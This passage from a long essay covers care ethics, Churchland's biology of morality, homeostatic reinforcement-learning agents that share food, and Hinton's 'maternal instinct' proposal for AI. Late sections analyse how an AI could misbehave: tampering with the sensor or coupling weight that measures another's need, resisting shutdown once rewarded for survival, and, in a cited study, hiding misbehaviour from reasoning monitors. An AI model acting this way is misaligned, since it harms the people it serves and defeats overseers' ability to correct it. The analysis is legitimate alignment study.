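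In *Caring animals and care ethics*, Wrage (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from philosophy. Care ethics, which feminist philosophers developed in the 1980s, treats meeting another's needs as central to morality, and parental care as the clearest example. But many care ethicists hold that feeling alone is not enough. Virginia Held says people must reflect on and educate their feelings, because care can become excessive or controlling. Annette Baier regards unreflective sympathy as only a forerunner of morality.

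Wrage argues that this standard is too high even for people. Parents comfort a crying child without examining their reasons, and a parent who had to deliberate first would seem worse for it. She therefore requires only that the carer responds to the other's need out of empathy and takes continuing responsibility within the relationship. The carer does not need to think about morality, because people can respond emotionally to what matters morally without making a judgement. For example, someone who delights in a rival's suffering responds to it as a good thing, even if he never thinks that it is.

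Wrage is persuasive about care within a relationship, where reflection is less necessary, partly because a parent can see from the child's reaction whether the care is working. But when the mother steals for her child, the child stops crying and she gets every sign that she has done well. The person she has harmed is outside the relationship, so empathy with her child cannot make her aware of that person's claim. In the abstract, Wrage answers the worry that animal care lacks evaluation by pointing to normativity in animals, but the evidence from van Schaik and colleagues suggests that most of this normativity concerns the animal's own partners.

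Churchland sees care as a platform for morality, which learned norms complete. Clipsham, reporting on one of her talks, says she acknowledged that the biology of caring does not amount to "real morality". In the introduction to *Braintrust*, she says that culture is hugely important to the values people live by, but that it is not her focus. She declines to define "moral" precisely. Hufendiek (2025), in *Questioning origins*, quotes her as saying that the word has fuzzy boundaries, like "house" or "vegetable". People tend to call serious matters, such as neglecting children, moral and to treat less serious ones, such as behaviour at a wedding, as conventions.

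Some critics think this account leaves out what makes morality distinctive. A reviewer in The American Interest (2013) argues that without a tendency to judge, caring is no different from other activities, such as foraging. The reviewer draws on the psychologist Robert Kurzban, who finds it peculiar that people want to punish others for acts that do not affect them, such as selling a body part. A mother's care for her own child does not obviously lead to an interest in whether strangers sell their kidneys.

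The same reviewer prefers the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that several moral concerns besides care are innate, including fairness, loyalty and authority. Churchland objects that there is too little biological evidence for these additions. The reviewer replies that studies of infants and monkeys suggest separate origins for fairness and authority. The best-known evidence for a sense of fairness in monkeys is weaker than it looks. Monkeys protest when an experimenter gives them cucumber and their neighbour a grape, but van Schaik and colleagues think they are probably disappointed in the experimenter, with whom they have a bond, rather than comparing their treatment with their neighbour's. An experiment with chimpanzees supports this explanation.

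Other theories trace morality to different abilities. In Tomasello's account, early humans became moral when they came to see their partners in cooperation as equally deserving. Hufendiek also describes the philosopher Philip Kitcher's view that morality in the narrow sense began as a way to correct failures of altruism. Kitcher accepts that altruism came first, but says that it favours those closest to the altruist and so cannot keep the peace in a larger group. On his account, a norm against theft would be moral because it restrains people who, like the mother, harm one person out of care for another.

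Hufendiek argues that Churchland and Kitcher disagree about what counts as moral, which biology alone cannot settle, rather than about what happened in evolution. She calls statements about the origin of morality "mixed claims" because each combines a historical hypothesis with an assumption about what morality is. Similarly, researchers must decide whether well-being consists in feeling happy, being satisfied with life or functioning well before they can find out whether commuting harms it.

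What premise 5 can establish depends on what "morality" means. If it means the serious norms of a group, whatever they are, then care and the other three processes probably do help to produce it. But in that sense the slaveholding society in Huck's story had a morality, and so does a criminal family whose members love one another, obey a code and read their rivals' intentions well. If "morality" means norms that people really ought to follow, the four processes are not enough, because they can produce bad norms too.

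### Care that favours its own

The most serious problem for the account is that care which spreads from oneself to one's own young favours them over everyone else. Outsiders might be worse off than if care had never widened beyond the self, because a parent will fight for her young as well as feed them.

Lactating rats and mice often attack intruders near the nest, including animals they would have tolerated before giving birth. In Churchland's account, as summarised in Petrenko's (2012) review of *Braintrust*, danger to the young triggers "protect-mine" tactics, so the aggression is part of the care. Ewes also favour their own young when they reject other ewes' lambs, and rats favour familiar strains when they seldom free trapped rats of unfamiliar ones.

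Experiments with oxytocin spray seemed to show the same pattern in people. Petrenko gives the results of a game in which men could keep their money, spend it to benefit their own group, or spend it in a way that benefited their group and also harmed a rival group. Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues published the experiment in 2010. The percentages show how many men mainly made each choice:

| Main choice | Placebo | Oxytocin |
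|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 52% | 17% |
| Benefit own group | 20% | 58% |
| Benefit own group and harm the other | 28% | 25% |

Oxytocin seems to have made participants less selfish and more loyal without making them more hostile. But only 49 men took part, so its true effect could have been to raise or lower hostility by more than 20 percentage points.

In 2011, De Dreu and colleagues reported in *Oxytocin Promotes Human Ethnocentrism* that Dutch men who had inhaled oxytocin favoured Dutch people over Arabs and Germans. In one test, the men decided whether to sacrifice one person to save several others. Those given oxytocin were less willing to sacrifice someone with a Dutch name than someone with a foreign one, whereas the name made little difference to men given a placebo. The evidence that oxytocin made men think worse of foreigners was weaker than the evidence that it made them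 favour their own group.

Later research gives reasons to doubt that this effect is general. Tarsha and Narvaez (2023), in *The evolved nest, oxytocin functioning, and prosocial development*, report that whether oxytocin increases hostility to outsiders depends on a person's history, including how securely attached they are. The doubts about small nasal spray trials also apply here. But the objection from partiality doesn't depend on these trials, because the ewes and rats show partiality without a spray, as do people who spend more on their child's birthday than on famine relief.

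Churchland does not regard such spending as a moral failing. Her main opponent here is the philosopher Peter Singer. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer accepts that altruism began with care for kin and group members, but argues that reasoning extends it. People who defend their conduct to others have to give reasons that those others could accept. "Because he is my child" will not persuade a neighbour who has a child of her own. Singer thinks that once people start to reason in this way, they have no good reason to stop until they give equal weight to the interests of every being that can suffer.

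Bregant reports Churchland's reply that Singer asks for more than morality requires. In a passage that Vernon quotes, she calls his philosophy "much more demanding, and much more meddlesome" than moderate people consider reasonable. She also objects that it infringes on liberty. Vernon asks whether she is bringing in a moral principle, that liberty matters more than equality, which has nothing to do with oxytocin. She is, and she needs to, because the biology explains why parents favour their children, but whether they are entitled to is a moral question.

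A better defence of partiality is that children do well when particular adults are devoted to them. If every parent divided their attention equally among all the world's children, no child would have anyone to rely on. Even an impartial person therefore has a reason to want parents to favour their own children. But this does not justify all favouritism. The mother may spend her evenings with her own child, but she may not take bread from a hungrier one. This defence relies on Singer's standard, since it justifies partiality by its benefits to everyone's children.

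Churchland could accept that norms must restrain partial care, but she would then need to explain what motivates people to adopt them. One possible answer is interdependence. Van Schaik and colleagues note that groups of foragers exchanged valuable goods such as obsidian knives and agreed to share food with other groups during famines. They suggest that dependence on people far away may be the source of the idea that some moral norms apply to everyone. But this explains concern only for people who could one day be useful, not for future generations or people too poor to offer anything in return.

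Reasoning might extend people's care the rest of the way. According to The Agonist (2019), the philosopher Thomas Nagel holds that people can reason by standards that suit the subject and do not simply serve evolved instincts. Churchland is "incredulous", and takes him to mean that pure reason can deduce moral principles that have no exceptions. But Nagel's view doesn't require such principles. Mathematicians have evolved brains, yet they judge a proof by whether it is valid. Someone could likewise notice that she has no good reason to count the neighbour's child for less than her own, without believing in any exceptionless rule. Churchland's own list includes problem-solving, so she need not deny that reasoning can widen care. It is less certain that reasoning can also motivate people to act.

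### Whether the origin of care justifies it

Some philosophers, usually citing Hume, object that no account of the brain could support a moral conclusion, because facts about what is never establish what ought to be. Churchland replies that Hume was attacking careless arguments, such as one that wives ought to obey their husbands because husbands are stronger. Hume himself connected morality to human nature, since he traced it to sentiment.

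She also distinguishes deriving from inferring. To derive a conclusion is to show that it must be true if the premises are true, and she agrees that no one can derive an "ought" from facts alone. But people constantly infer what they ought to do without such proof. Someone with a terrible toothache ought to see a dentist, and someone with a fire on the stove ought to throw baking soda on it. She argues that if people can infer what to do from facts in medicine and carpentry, they can also do so in social life.

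Churchland's examples work because nobody disputes the aim. The person with toothache wants the pain to stop, and the only question is how. Facts can settle moral questions in the same way when people share an aim. Churchland recalls that, as a girl, she tested the medieval practice of trial by ordeal by having a friend falsely accuse her of theft and then putting her hand on a hot stove, which burned her. Anyone who wants courts to spare the innocent should reject trial by ordeal once they know that innocent people burn too. But the mother and the shopkeeper want different things. More facts about hunger or trade may help them compromise, but will not settle whose need should come first.

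Petrenko makes a related criticism, that Churchland explains how people figure things out but not how they justify their conclusions. If people behave more selfishly in the dark, this does not mean that a lower moral standard applies at night. He also imagines drug companies reducing the number of people's oxytocin receptors. Care for kin would then stop being a moral value if it is valuable only because human brains happen to produce it. Evolution may also have produced xenophobia and sexual coercion as well as care, so an evolved origin cannot be what makes care good.

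Churchland can partly reply that xenophobia conflicts with other things people value, such as peace and the safety of their friends, and that people can weigh these against it. This gives many people a reason to resist xenophobia. But it gives no reason to someone who feels no such conflict because he cares only for his own group and his group is winning.

Churchland also rejects an objection by the philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued that goodness cannot be a natural property such as happiness, because "happiness is good" is informative, whereas "happiness is happiness" is not. She answers that light is electromagnetic radiation even though the two terms differ in meaning, so goodness could also be a natural property. This answers Moore's objection but doesn't show which natural property goodness is. Physicists discovered what light is by experiment, and Bregant asks how anyone could discover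 what goodness is. He adds that Churchland never makes clear whether moral properties are the same as neurobiological ones or only depend on them.

Other philosophers draw the opposite lesson from evolution, that it undermines moral beliefs. Sharon Street gave the best-known argument of this kind in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against realism, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, and a realist has to say how this influence relates to the truths about value. If the two are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence for people's values to be mostly right. If the realist says that selection favoured ancestors who recognised those truths, there is a simpler explanation. Parents who felt that their children mattered looked after them and left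 more descendants, whether or not their children really mattered.

Churchland's account of parental care is an explanation of this simpler kind, so it strengthens Street's case against realism. That case does not threaten Churchland's own position in the same way, because she doesn't claim that values exist independently of what people care about. Bregant quotes her view that morality is "grounded in our biology, in our capacity for compassion". Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things, not that nothing is valuable.

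Both positions imply that creatures with different natures could have different values. Darwin suggested that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A realist would say these women were mistaken. Churchland could say that we have every reason to oppose them, given what we care about, but it is harder for her to say they are mistaken.

Singer has tried to use evolutionary explanations more selectively. He argues that they undermine the intuition that one's own child matters more than a stranger's, because selection would have produced it whether or not it was true. He thinks they don't undermine impartial concern, because it comes from reason. But his argument also depends on the belief that suffering is bad, and selection would obviously have favored animals that felt this way about their own suffering. If an evolved origin discredits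 a belief, it discredits this one too. Singer therefore needs to argue for impartiality, and Churchland for letting parents put their own children first, without relying on where partiality came from.

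## Machines that regulate themselves and share another's need

A machine has no offspring to favour and has inherited no care for anyone. According to premise 6, it could still acquire concern for others if it regulated its own internal state, because care in mammals began with self-regulation. Researchers have built simple agents of this kind in simulation. An agent is a program that senses its surroundings and chooses actions. A few lines of mathematics define each agent's motives, so researchers can often work out exactly why it helps another agent or lets it starve.

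### Robots with something to lose

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed giving robots the goal of preserving themselves through homeostasis, and having that goal govern their other goals. They point out that engineers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. A chess program is built to win because its programmers wanted it to, and nothing happens to it if it loses. Soft materials and electronic skin that detects damage could give a robot a body to look after. Man and Damasio suggest that such a robot might acquire an equivalent of feeling and care about what it does.

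Chella (2023), in *Artificial consciousness*, explains how this is supposed to lead to empathy. A disturbance that pushes the robot away from its stable state might correspond to a negative feeling, and one that returns it to that state might correspond to a positive feeling. A robot with something like feelings could then feel some empathy for people. But this last step needs its own explanation, because caring about its own low battery doesn't yet give a robot a reason to care about someone else's hunger.

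Four years later, Man and Damasio joined Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) in *Preventing antisocial robots*, which argues that machines need both vulnerability and empathy. It criticises existing work on artificial empathy for focusing on recognising emotions and performing suitable responses. A sociopath can do both without being moved by anyone's suffering. In Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, a University of Southern California article, Damasio says that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

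The same article describes a machine with internal variables that represent its "health". Undesired actions would upset their balance and good actions would stabilise it. But if programmers simply decide which actions upset the balance, "health" is an ordinary penalty under another name. Vulnerability adds something only if another's trouble affects the machine through the same process that regulates its own condition. (Such a machine might also be able to suffer, which is why, as Chella notes, there has been a call for a moratorium on artificial consciousness until 2050.)

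### Reward as the reduction of need

Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and comes to prefer the actions that bring more reward. Normally a programmer decides what earns a reward. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the agent's internal state. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define the agent's drive, *D*, as a measure of how far this state is from its set point, the state the agent is built to maintain. The reward is the amount by which the drive falls from one step to the next:

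*rₜ₊₁ = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)*

Here *β* is a positive constant that sets the scale. If the drive rises, the reward is negative.

Suppose an agent's energy has a set point of 0 and its drive is the square of its energy level. A meal that adds 0.1 lowers the drive by 0.11 at −0.6, but by only 0.03 at −0.2. Food is therefore more rewarding to a hungrier agent and slightly unpleasant to one at the set point, without a separate rule about when to eat.

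Keramati and Gutkin meant this as a theory of animals, and it explains some behaviour that simple regulation does not. In one experiment, animals received a cue each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the animals got the cue but no alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent rewarded for reducing its drive learned to do the same, because warming up early kept it closer to its set point over the following hours.

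### Seeing a partner's need and sharing it

Man and Naoto Yoshida of Kyoto University later tested whether self-regulation could lead to helping. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) begins with a task based on de Waal's observation that capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. One agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that cannot get food on its own. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step, a High agent that does not eat has a 10% chance of becoming Low, and a Low agent stays Low until it eats. If either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends for both.

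Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent with the food, training each 20 times:

- The first knew nothing of its partner's energy and had only its own drive.
- The second could observe its partner's energy but still had only its own drive.
- The third could not observe its partner's energy, but its drive included its partner's.
- The fourth could observe its partner's energy and also had the combined drive.

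The combined drive was

*D = D_self + w × D_partner*

with the weight *w* set at 0.5. This design is called homeostatic coupling. The partner's hunger counts as part of the agent's own need, at half strength.

The first two versions rarely passed food, and their episodes stayed short. Both coupled versions kept themselves and their partners going for much longer. Observing the partner made help more accurate but did not motivate it. The coupled agent that could not see its partner still passed food very often, whereas the one that could see passed it mainly when the partner was Low.

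The same pattern appeared in two harder tasks. In the first, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to a partner confined at the other end. In the second, two agents moved around a field, and either could collect food, eat it or give it away. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could not move, and occasional accidents dropped an agent straight to that level. It would then starve unless its partner brought food, which only coupled agents learned to do.

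Yoshida and Man describe their agents as vulnerable, meaning that an agent in poor condition becomes less able to look after itself. But by that definition, the agents are vulnerable only in the field task. In the other two tasks, a hungry agent can do everything a well-fed one can until the episode ends. Coupling also produced helping in those two tasks, so helping did not require this kind of vulnerability, contrary to what the proposals for vulnerable robots would suggest.

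### The food-sharing decision, worked through

In the food-sharing task, Yoshida and Man set an agent's drive at −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when the agent is High, and at −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, when it is Low. Moving from Low to High therefore lowers the drive by about 2.94.

Suppose the agent is High and its partner is Low. If the agent eats, it is certain to stay High, and the partner stays Low. If it passes the food, it has a 10% chance of becoming Low, which raises its expected drive by 0.1 × 2.94, or 0.29. But the partner becomes High, which at *w* = 0.5 lowers the agent's combined drive by 1.47, so passing is clearly better. Without coupling, the partner's change has no effect on the agent's drive, and passing only raises the agent's expected drive by 0.29.

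If both are Low, eating lowers the combined drive by 2.94 and passing lowers it by only 1.47. The agent feeds itself first, and can feed its partner on the next step. The same calculation for all four situations gives the weight at which passing becomes better than eating, for an agent that looks one step ahead:

| Agent | Partner | Passes food if |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | *w* is above 0.1 |
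| High | High | *w* is above 1 |
| Low | Low | *w* is above 1 |
| Low | High | *w* is above 10 |

When the agent is High and the partner Low, the condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, *rb > c*, with *w* in place of relatedness. With a weight between 0.1 and 1, the agent helps once its own need is met. With a weight above 1, it puts the partner first when both are hungry. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed machines that care more about people than about themselves. Such a machine would need a weight above 1. With a weight above 10, the agent never eats, so it starves and the episode ends for the partner as well.

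The calculation also explains why the coupled agent that could not see its partner gave away so much food. Two steps after the partner's last meal, there is a 19% chance that the partner has become Low. At *w* = 0.5, that chance already makes passing food worthwhile for a High agent.

### Why the uncoupled agents let their partners starve

It is tempting to conclude from these experiments that seeing another's need never motivates a self-regulating agent to help. But the result depends heavily on how the agents earn their reward. If every reward counts equally, the drives in the middle of an episode cancel out, because each is subtracted once and added once. The total is

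*β(D_start − D_end)*

An agent that begins and ends in the same state receives the same total reward whether it lives for ten steps or 2,000, so survival itself is not rewarded.

Keramati and Gutkin recognised part of this problem. They compare the drive to height on a hill. If a walker counts every metre climbed or descended equally, the total depends only on where the walk starts and finishes, so a dangerous detour makes no difference. They therefore argue that animals must discount future rewards, giving them less weight the later they come. A discounting agent does best to reach its set point quickly and stay there.

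Yoshida and Man discounted rewards by 1% per step, but this does not make survival valuable. An agent that keeps its drive constant still earns the same total however long it lives. In the food-sharing task, an uncoupled agent that eats at every step reaches a drive of 0.05 immediately and stays there. Since that is the lowest drive possible, no other behaviour can earn more, even with better eyesight or longer training. Its partner typically starves after about 20 steps, which ends the episode but does not reduce the agent's total reward. Yoshida and Man point out that eating is always best for the agent's own homeostasis.

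The field task gives an uncoupled agent no reason to save its injured partner, although it looks more favourable to mutual aid because either agent may one day need rescuing. Accidents happen only while both agents can move, so the agent is safer while its partner lies injured, and it loses nothing if the partner dies.

A different reward could have produced the opposite result. If the agent also received 1 point for every step it survived, with the same discounting, an episode of 20 steps would be worth about 18 points and one that never ended would be worth 100. Observing its partner's energy would then matter a great deal, because the agent would have a strong reason to pass food before the partner starved, even with no coupling. It would be protecting its own survival, as a climber does by looking after the person holding the rope. Biologists use this kind of interdependence to explain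 help between unrelated animals.

The experiments show that observation is not enough for agents that value neither their partner's welfare nor their own survival. Man and Damasio's robots were supposed to value survival, but the simulated agents, though they have needs, lose little by dying. Adding a reward for survival would fix this, but a machine rewarded for surviving may resist being switched off. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, acknowledge this risk but think that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous.

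A follow-up study, Sanyal's *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026), removed the link between the two agents' survival, so the partner's death does not end the agent's episode. The agent plans ahead instead of learning, and scores each course of action by its own predicted internal state. In a one-step task, the agent has an energy of 0.55 and one item of food, and its partner has an energy of 0.20. The agent eats the food unless the weight on its partner's distress is above about 0.91. It gives up a lot by passing the food, ending with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79, whereas a High agent in Yoshida and Man's task gives up only its protection against a 10% risk.

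Agents stopped helping when Sanyal disconnected the coupling or fed it the wrong signal about the partner's energy, while a sham change had no effect. In a longer task, where the agent had to fetch food and carry it along a corridor, a coupling weight of 0.25 was enough for a rescue when living and moving used little energy. When they used more, no weight up to 1 led to a rescue.

Sanyal admits that observation alone could not have led his agent to help, because the partner's state could affect the agent's choices only through coupling. Balogh proved this more generally for learners whose objective and inputs leave out what happens to the recipient. Sanyal still denies that coupling is just a reward for the partner's welfare, since the partner's distress first changes the agent's internal state, and the agent scores only that state. This difference is smaller than it seems, because one of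 the four quantities in the score is the coupled distress itself, so the partner's suffering lowers the score much as a term for its welfare would.

### Reading need from an expression

In the first experiments, the simulation gave the coupled agent an exact measure of its partner's hunger. Animals have to infer this from cries, faces and behaviour, so Yoshida and Man gave both agents an "expression", a set of five numbers calculated from their energy by the same fixed formula. The agent with the food could observe its own energy and expression, so it could learn to infer energy from expression. It then applied this "self-decoder" to its partner's expression and used the resulting estimate in its combined drive.

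They tested this in the food-sharing task and on the row of five squares. The table gives the average number of steps, over 20 runs, that both agents survived in the second task, with 95% confidence intervals. It also includes agents with untrained decoders, which turned expressions into arbitrary numbers.

| Agent with the food | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes expression, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
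| Observes decoded energy, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling, observes expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupling, observes decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

The partner uses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies at −1, so if it starts at 0 and never eats, it lasts about 333 steps. Partners of uncoupled agents survived about that long, which suggests they got almost no help. With coupling and a trained decoder, the pairs survived six to eight times as long.

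This part of the work comes closest to co-option, since the agent learns something about its own body and then uses it to understand another's need. But the designers arranged this reuse and made it easy by giving both agents the same formula for expressions. A robot could not learn to recognize a child's needs this way, because their bodies show need differently.

Yoshida and Man suspect that the surprising results with untrained decoders have something to do with energy being continuous in this task, since such decoders did not help in the food-sharing task. A random decoder may also sometimes, by chance, give a lower reading when the partner gets food. The wide confidence intervals fit this explanation, because they suggest that some runs went well and others badly. In the successful runs, the agent would have fed its partner while regulating a number that did not properly measure its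 partner's hunger.

An agent that regulates a reading of its partner's need might get more reward by changing the reading than by meeting the need. Suppose the partner's energy is −0.6, so its drive is 0.36. A meal raises its energy to −0.5 and lowers its drive to 0.25. With *w* = 0.5 and the value of 100 that Yoshida and Man used for *β*, the agent receives a reward of 5.5. If the agent could instead put a mask on its partner that showed a well-fed agent's expression, the decoded drive would fall from 0.36 to 0, and the agent would receive 18. The partner would starve about 130 steps later, but the agent would lose no reward.

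Yoshida and Man's agents had no mask, but a real machine might have the equivalent. A nursing robot that judged pain from patients' faces could learn that a sedative makes them look better faster than treating the cause does. The right aim is to couple the robot to the patient's actual condition, as Balogh does by judging harm from the recipient's state instead of a report about it. Outside a simulation, however, every machine has to detect that condition through a sensor, which it may be able to influence.

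The agent could also tamper with the coupling. Suppose that, in the food-sharing task, it could set *w* to zero. When its partner is Low, this would lower its drive by 1.50, whereas feeding the partner brings an expected net gain of only 1.18. An agent that learns from the rewards it receives would come to prefer switching the coupling off, which is like taking the pill that the father in the flooded house refuses. To refuse as he does, the agent would have to predict what each action will do to its partner and judge the outcome by its current *w*, not the value *w* would have afterwards.

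### Where the weight could come from

These agents helped because of the coupling, which the designers wrote in. In an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) called it a "hypothetical" term and concluded that helping requires some motivation beyond each individual's homeostasis. That is almost the opposite of the claim that self-care grows into care for others. The experiments show that a term for another's need is sufficient for helping in these tasks. Premise 6 also requires a way for a self-regulating machine to acquire that term.

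A self-regulating machine might learn to care for others. Christov-Moore and colleagues argued in 2025 that a mortal agent will try to keep as many future options open as it can, because death closes all of them, and that if it depends on others, it will learn to protect their ability to act as well. They cite a simulation of an agent and its pet, in which the agent gave up some of its own freedom of movement so that the pet could move more. The designers had not given the agent a goal of helping the pet, but it did so only when they included the pet's states in the situation whose variety it was trying to increase, so they had still linked the agent's goal to the pet.

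A robot that needs people to repair it has a reason to help them, but it may lose that reason once it can repair itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues also suggest that an agent may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself. This would be a more lasting basis for care, but the pet simulation does not show an agent doing this.

The weight can also depend on kinship. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) describes agents with simple artificial genes. Each agent's reward includes the other agents' rewards, multiplied by the share of genes they have in common. Two agents that share three genes out of four give each other's rewards a weight of 0.75. In a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by *c* and raises the other's by *b*, these agents cooperate only if 0.75*b* is greater than *c*. Kinship explains why the weight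 differs between partners, but programmers again supplied the rule.

Selection can also act on motives that designers provide. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), agents run by language models competed to survive. Each agent was selfish, focused on kin, reciprocal or concerned for everyone. The selfish agents did badly in every setting, partly because they attacked one another. Reciprocal agents did best when agents could easily identify one another, and universally concerned agents did best when they could not. However, language models learn from human writing, in which selfish characters often fare badly, so the agents may have been imitating those stories.

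Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, built much less into their simulation. They started with 2,000 agents on a grid, each controlled by a small neural network with random connections. The agents used energy, gained it by eating plants, and died if it ran out. An agent with enough energy could produce an offspring, which appeared next to it and inherited its network with small random changes. The agents did not learn during their lives, and nothing rewarded them for feeding their young. They could see which neighbours were infants and which were their own offspring, and could give a neighbour one plant's worth of energy from their own supply.

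The researchers then made life harder for infants, for example by slowing their movement or reducing the energy they got from each plant. In simulations where being fed extended an infant's life more, agents fed others more often and favoured their own offspring more strongly. Hamilton's rule predicts this result, with *r* close to 1 because parent and offspring had almost identical networks.

The researchers then tested how the agents directed this help. Hiding the signal that identified an agent's own offspring weakened the pattern, and placing newborns at random on the grid weakened it considerably more. Being born next to a parent thus mattered more than the parent's ability to recognise its young, which fits evidence that many animals rely on familiarity to find their kin.

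This is good evidence that care for offspring can evolve in artificial agents without anyone designing it, but it is no evidence that such care has to grow out of self-care. The networks received information about nearby plants and agents but none about the agent's own energy, so a starving agent would have behaved the same way as a well-fed one in the same surroundings. The agents therefore had no sense of hunger that evolution could have extended into feeding their young.

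A test of premise 6 would combine the two kinds of simulation. In one group, agents would sense their own energy, have a drive to regulate it, and inherit a weight on their offspring's drive, with the weight initially set to zero. A comparison group would start with the same drive but could evolve parental feeding only through a separate set of connections. If selection raised the weight in the first group, and care evolved sooner or worked better there than in the comparison group, self-regulation would have given evolution a useful starting point for care.

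## Parental care as a model for artificial intelligence

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on artificial neural networks, thinks people will be safe among far more intelligent machines only if those machines care for them as a mother cares for her baby. The machines "will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said (Fortune, 2025). He made this proposal in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Hinton expects such machines to develop a strong desire to survive and gain control, and he doubts that technology companies can keep them submissive. "That's not going to work," he said (Egan, *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*). The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, so he wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts".

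According to Entrepreneur, Hinton admitted that he did not know how to do this. When an interviewer asked him in November 2025 whether anyone had started work on the idea, he answered "Not really", and added, "We have to make it care about us more than it cares about itself." This is a high standard, and mammals often fail to meet it when they are hungry. Balogh, who quotes the exchange, has since tried to build a simple version of the idea.

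A machine that can rewrite its own code could also delete its concern for people. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes Hinton's first answer, that most caring machines would not want to do this because they would not want people to die. By October 2026 he seemed less sure. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife, he questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that would last in such a system. He still thought people would be "toast" without one.

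Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist known for her work on machine vision, spoke at the same Las Vegas conference and called the maternal model "the wrong way to frame it", according to TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*. She wants AI that protects people's dignity and agency, as The Digital Speaker's *The Godfather of AI Says Obedience Won't Save Us* reports. The maternal model leaves out agency, because a baby has very little of it to protect.

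Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, argues that people need governance and accountability from AI, not a dated view of motherhood. Governance would not answer Hinton's question, since rules about who may release a machine do not settle how it will treat people once they can no longer control it. But Boran also recalls Hinton's warning that superintelligent AI could manage people as an adult manages a three-year-old, with the digital equivalent of sweets. Hinton therefore describes both the danger and his proposed remedy as a relationship between adult and child, and the two differ in what the adult wants for the child.

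Other critics doubt that there is a maternal instinct to copy. The mouse experiments partly support them, because whether a mouse looks after a pup depends on its hormones, experience and hunger. Hinton's proposal requires a disposition that depends much less on such conditions.

### Which features of parental care a machine would need

Churchland has not taken a position on whether engineers could reproduce a mother's care. In a 2020 TechTalks interview, *Will artificial intelligence have a conscience?*, she said that feelings of reward and punishment are essential for animals to learn about their surroundings but may not be for artificial networks. "We just don't know," she said. Artificial networks can produce complicated results without proteins or membranes, and nobody knows what else they don't need. She thought engineers might have to build in something like emotions, and advised them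 to try all kinds of things. Premise 6 therefore goes further than she does, as would a confident denial of it.

The evidence is now clearer on whether a machine would need some features of parental care. Shared genes are the easiest to do without, because they explain why parental care evolved rather than how it works in a living animal. Since a machine shares no genes with people, its care for them would have to come from some other history in which caring for people was advantageous, or from designers who build it in directly.

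Natural selection has acted on mammals for roughly 200 million years. Training is a much faster substitute, in which developers keep the versions of a model that do well and discard the rest. But developers usually judge a model by its observable behaviour, so training can reward the appearance of care, whereas a mother that only appeared to care would have lost her young. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

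A mouse pup has few needs, and its cries and smell signal them fairly reliably. People can tell a machine what they need in words, which are far more precise than cries, so a machine could have better signals of simple needs, such as water or pain relief, than a mother mouse does. But people also lie, change their minds, disagree with one another and ask for things that will hurt them. The relationship between a mouse and her pup is not much help with a decision about whether to leave a marriage.

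A machine may not need anything like hormones. In mammals, hormones prepare the circuit for care around the time of birth, but a machine that should always care about people doesn't need that timing. The prairie voles without oxytocin receptors show that even a mammal can form bonds and raise young without one of the main signals. Copying hormonal control too closely might also make the machine's care change as easily as a mouse's does.

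A body at risk is the most controversial item. Man and Damasio want robots to have one, but Yoshida and Man's coupled agents could help a partner without being vulnerable themselves. Making robots vulnerable could also make people less safe. Hinton made his proposal because he fears machines that want to stay alive, and a designer who tries to make a machine caring by giving it a need for self-preservation creates that motive.

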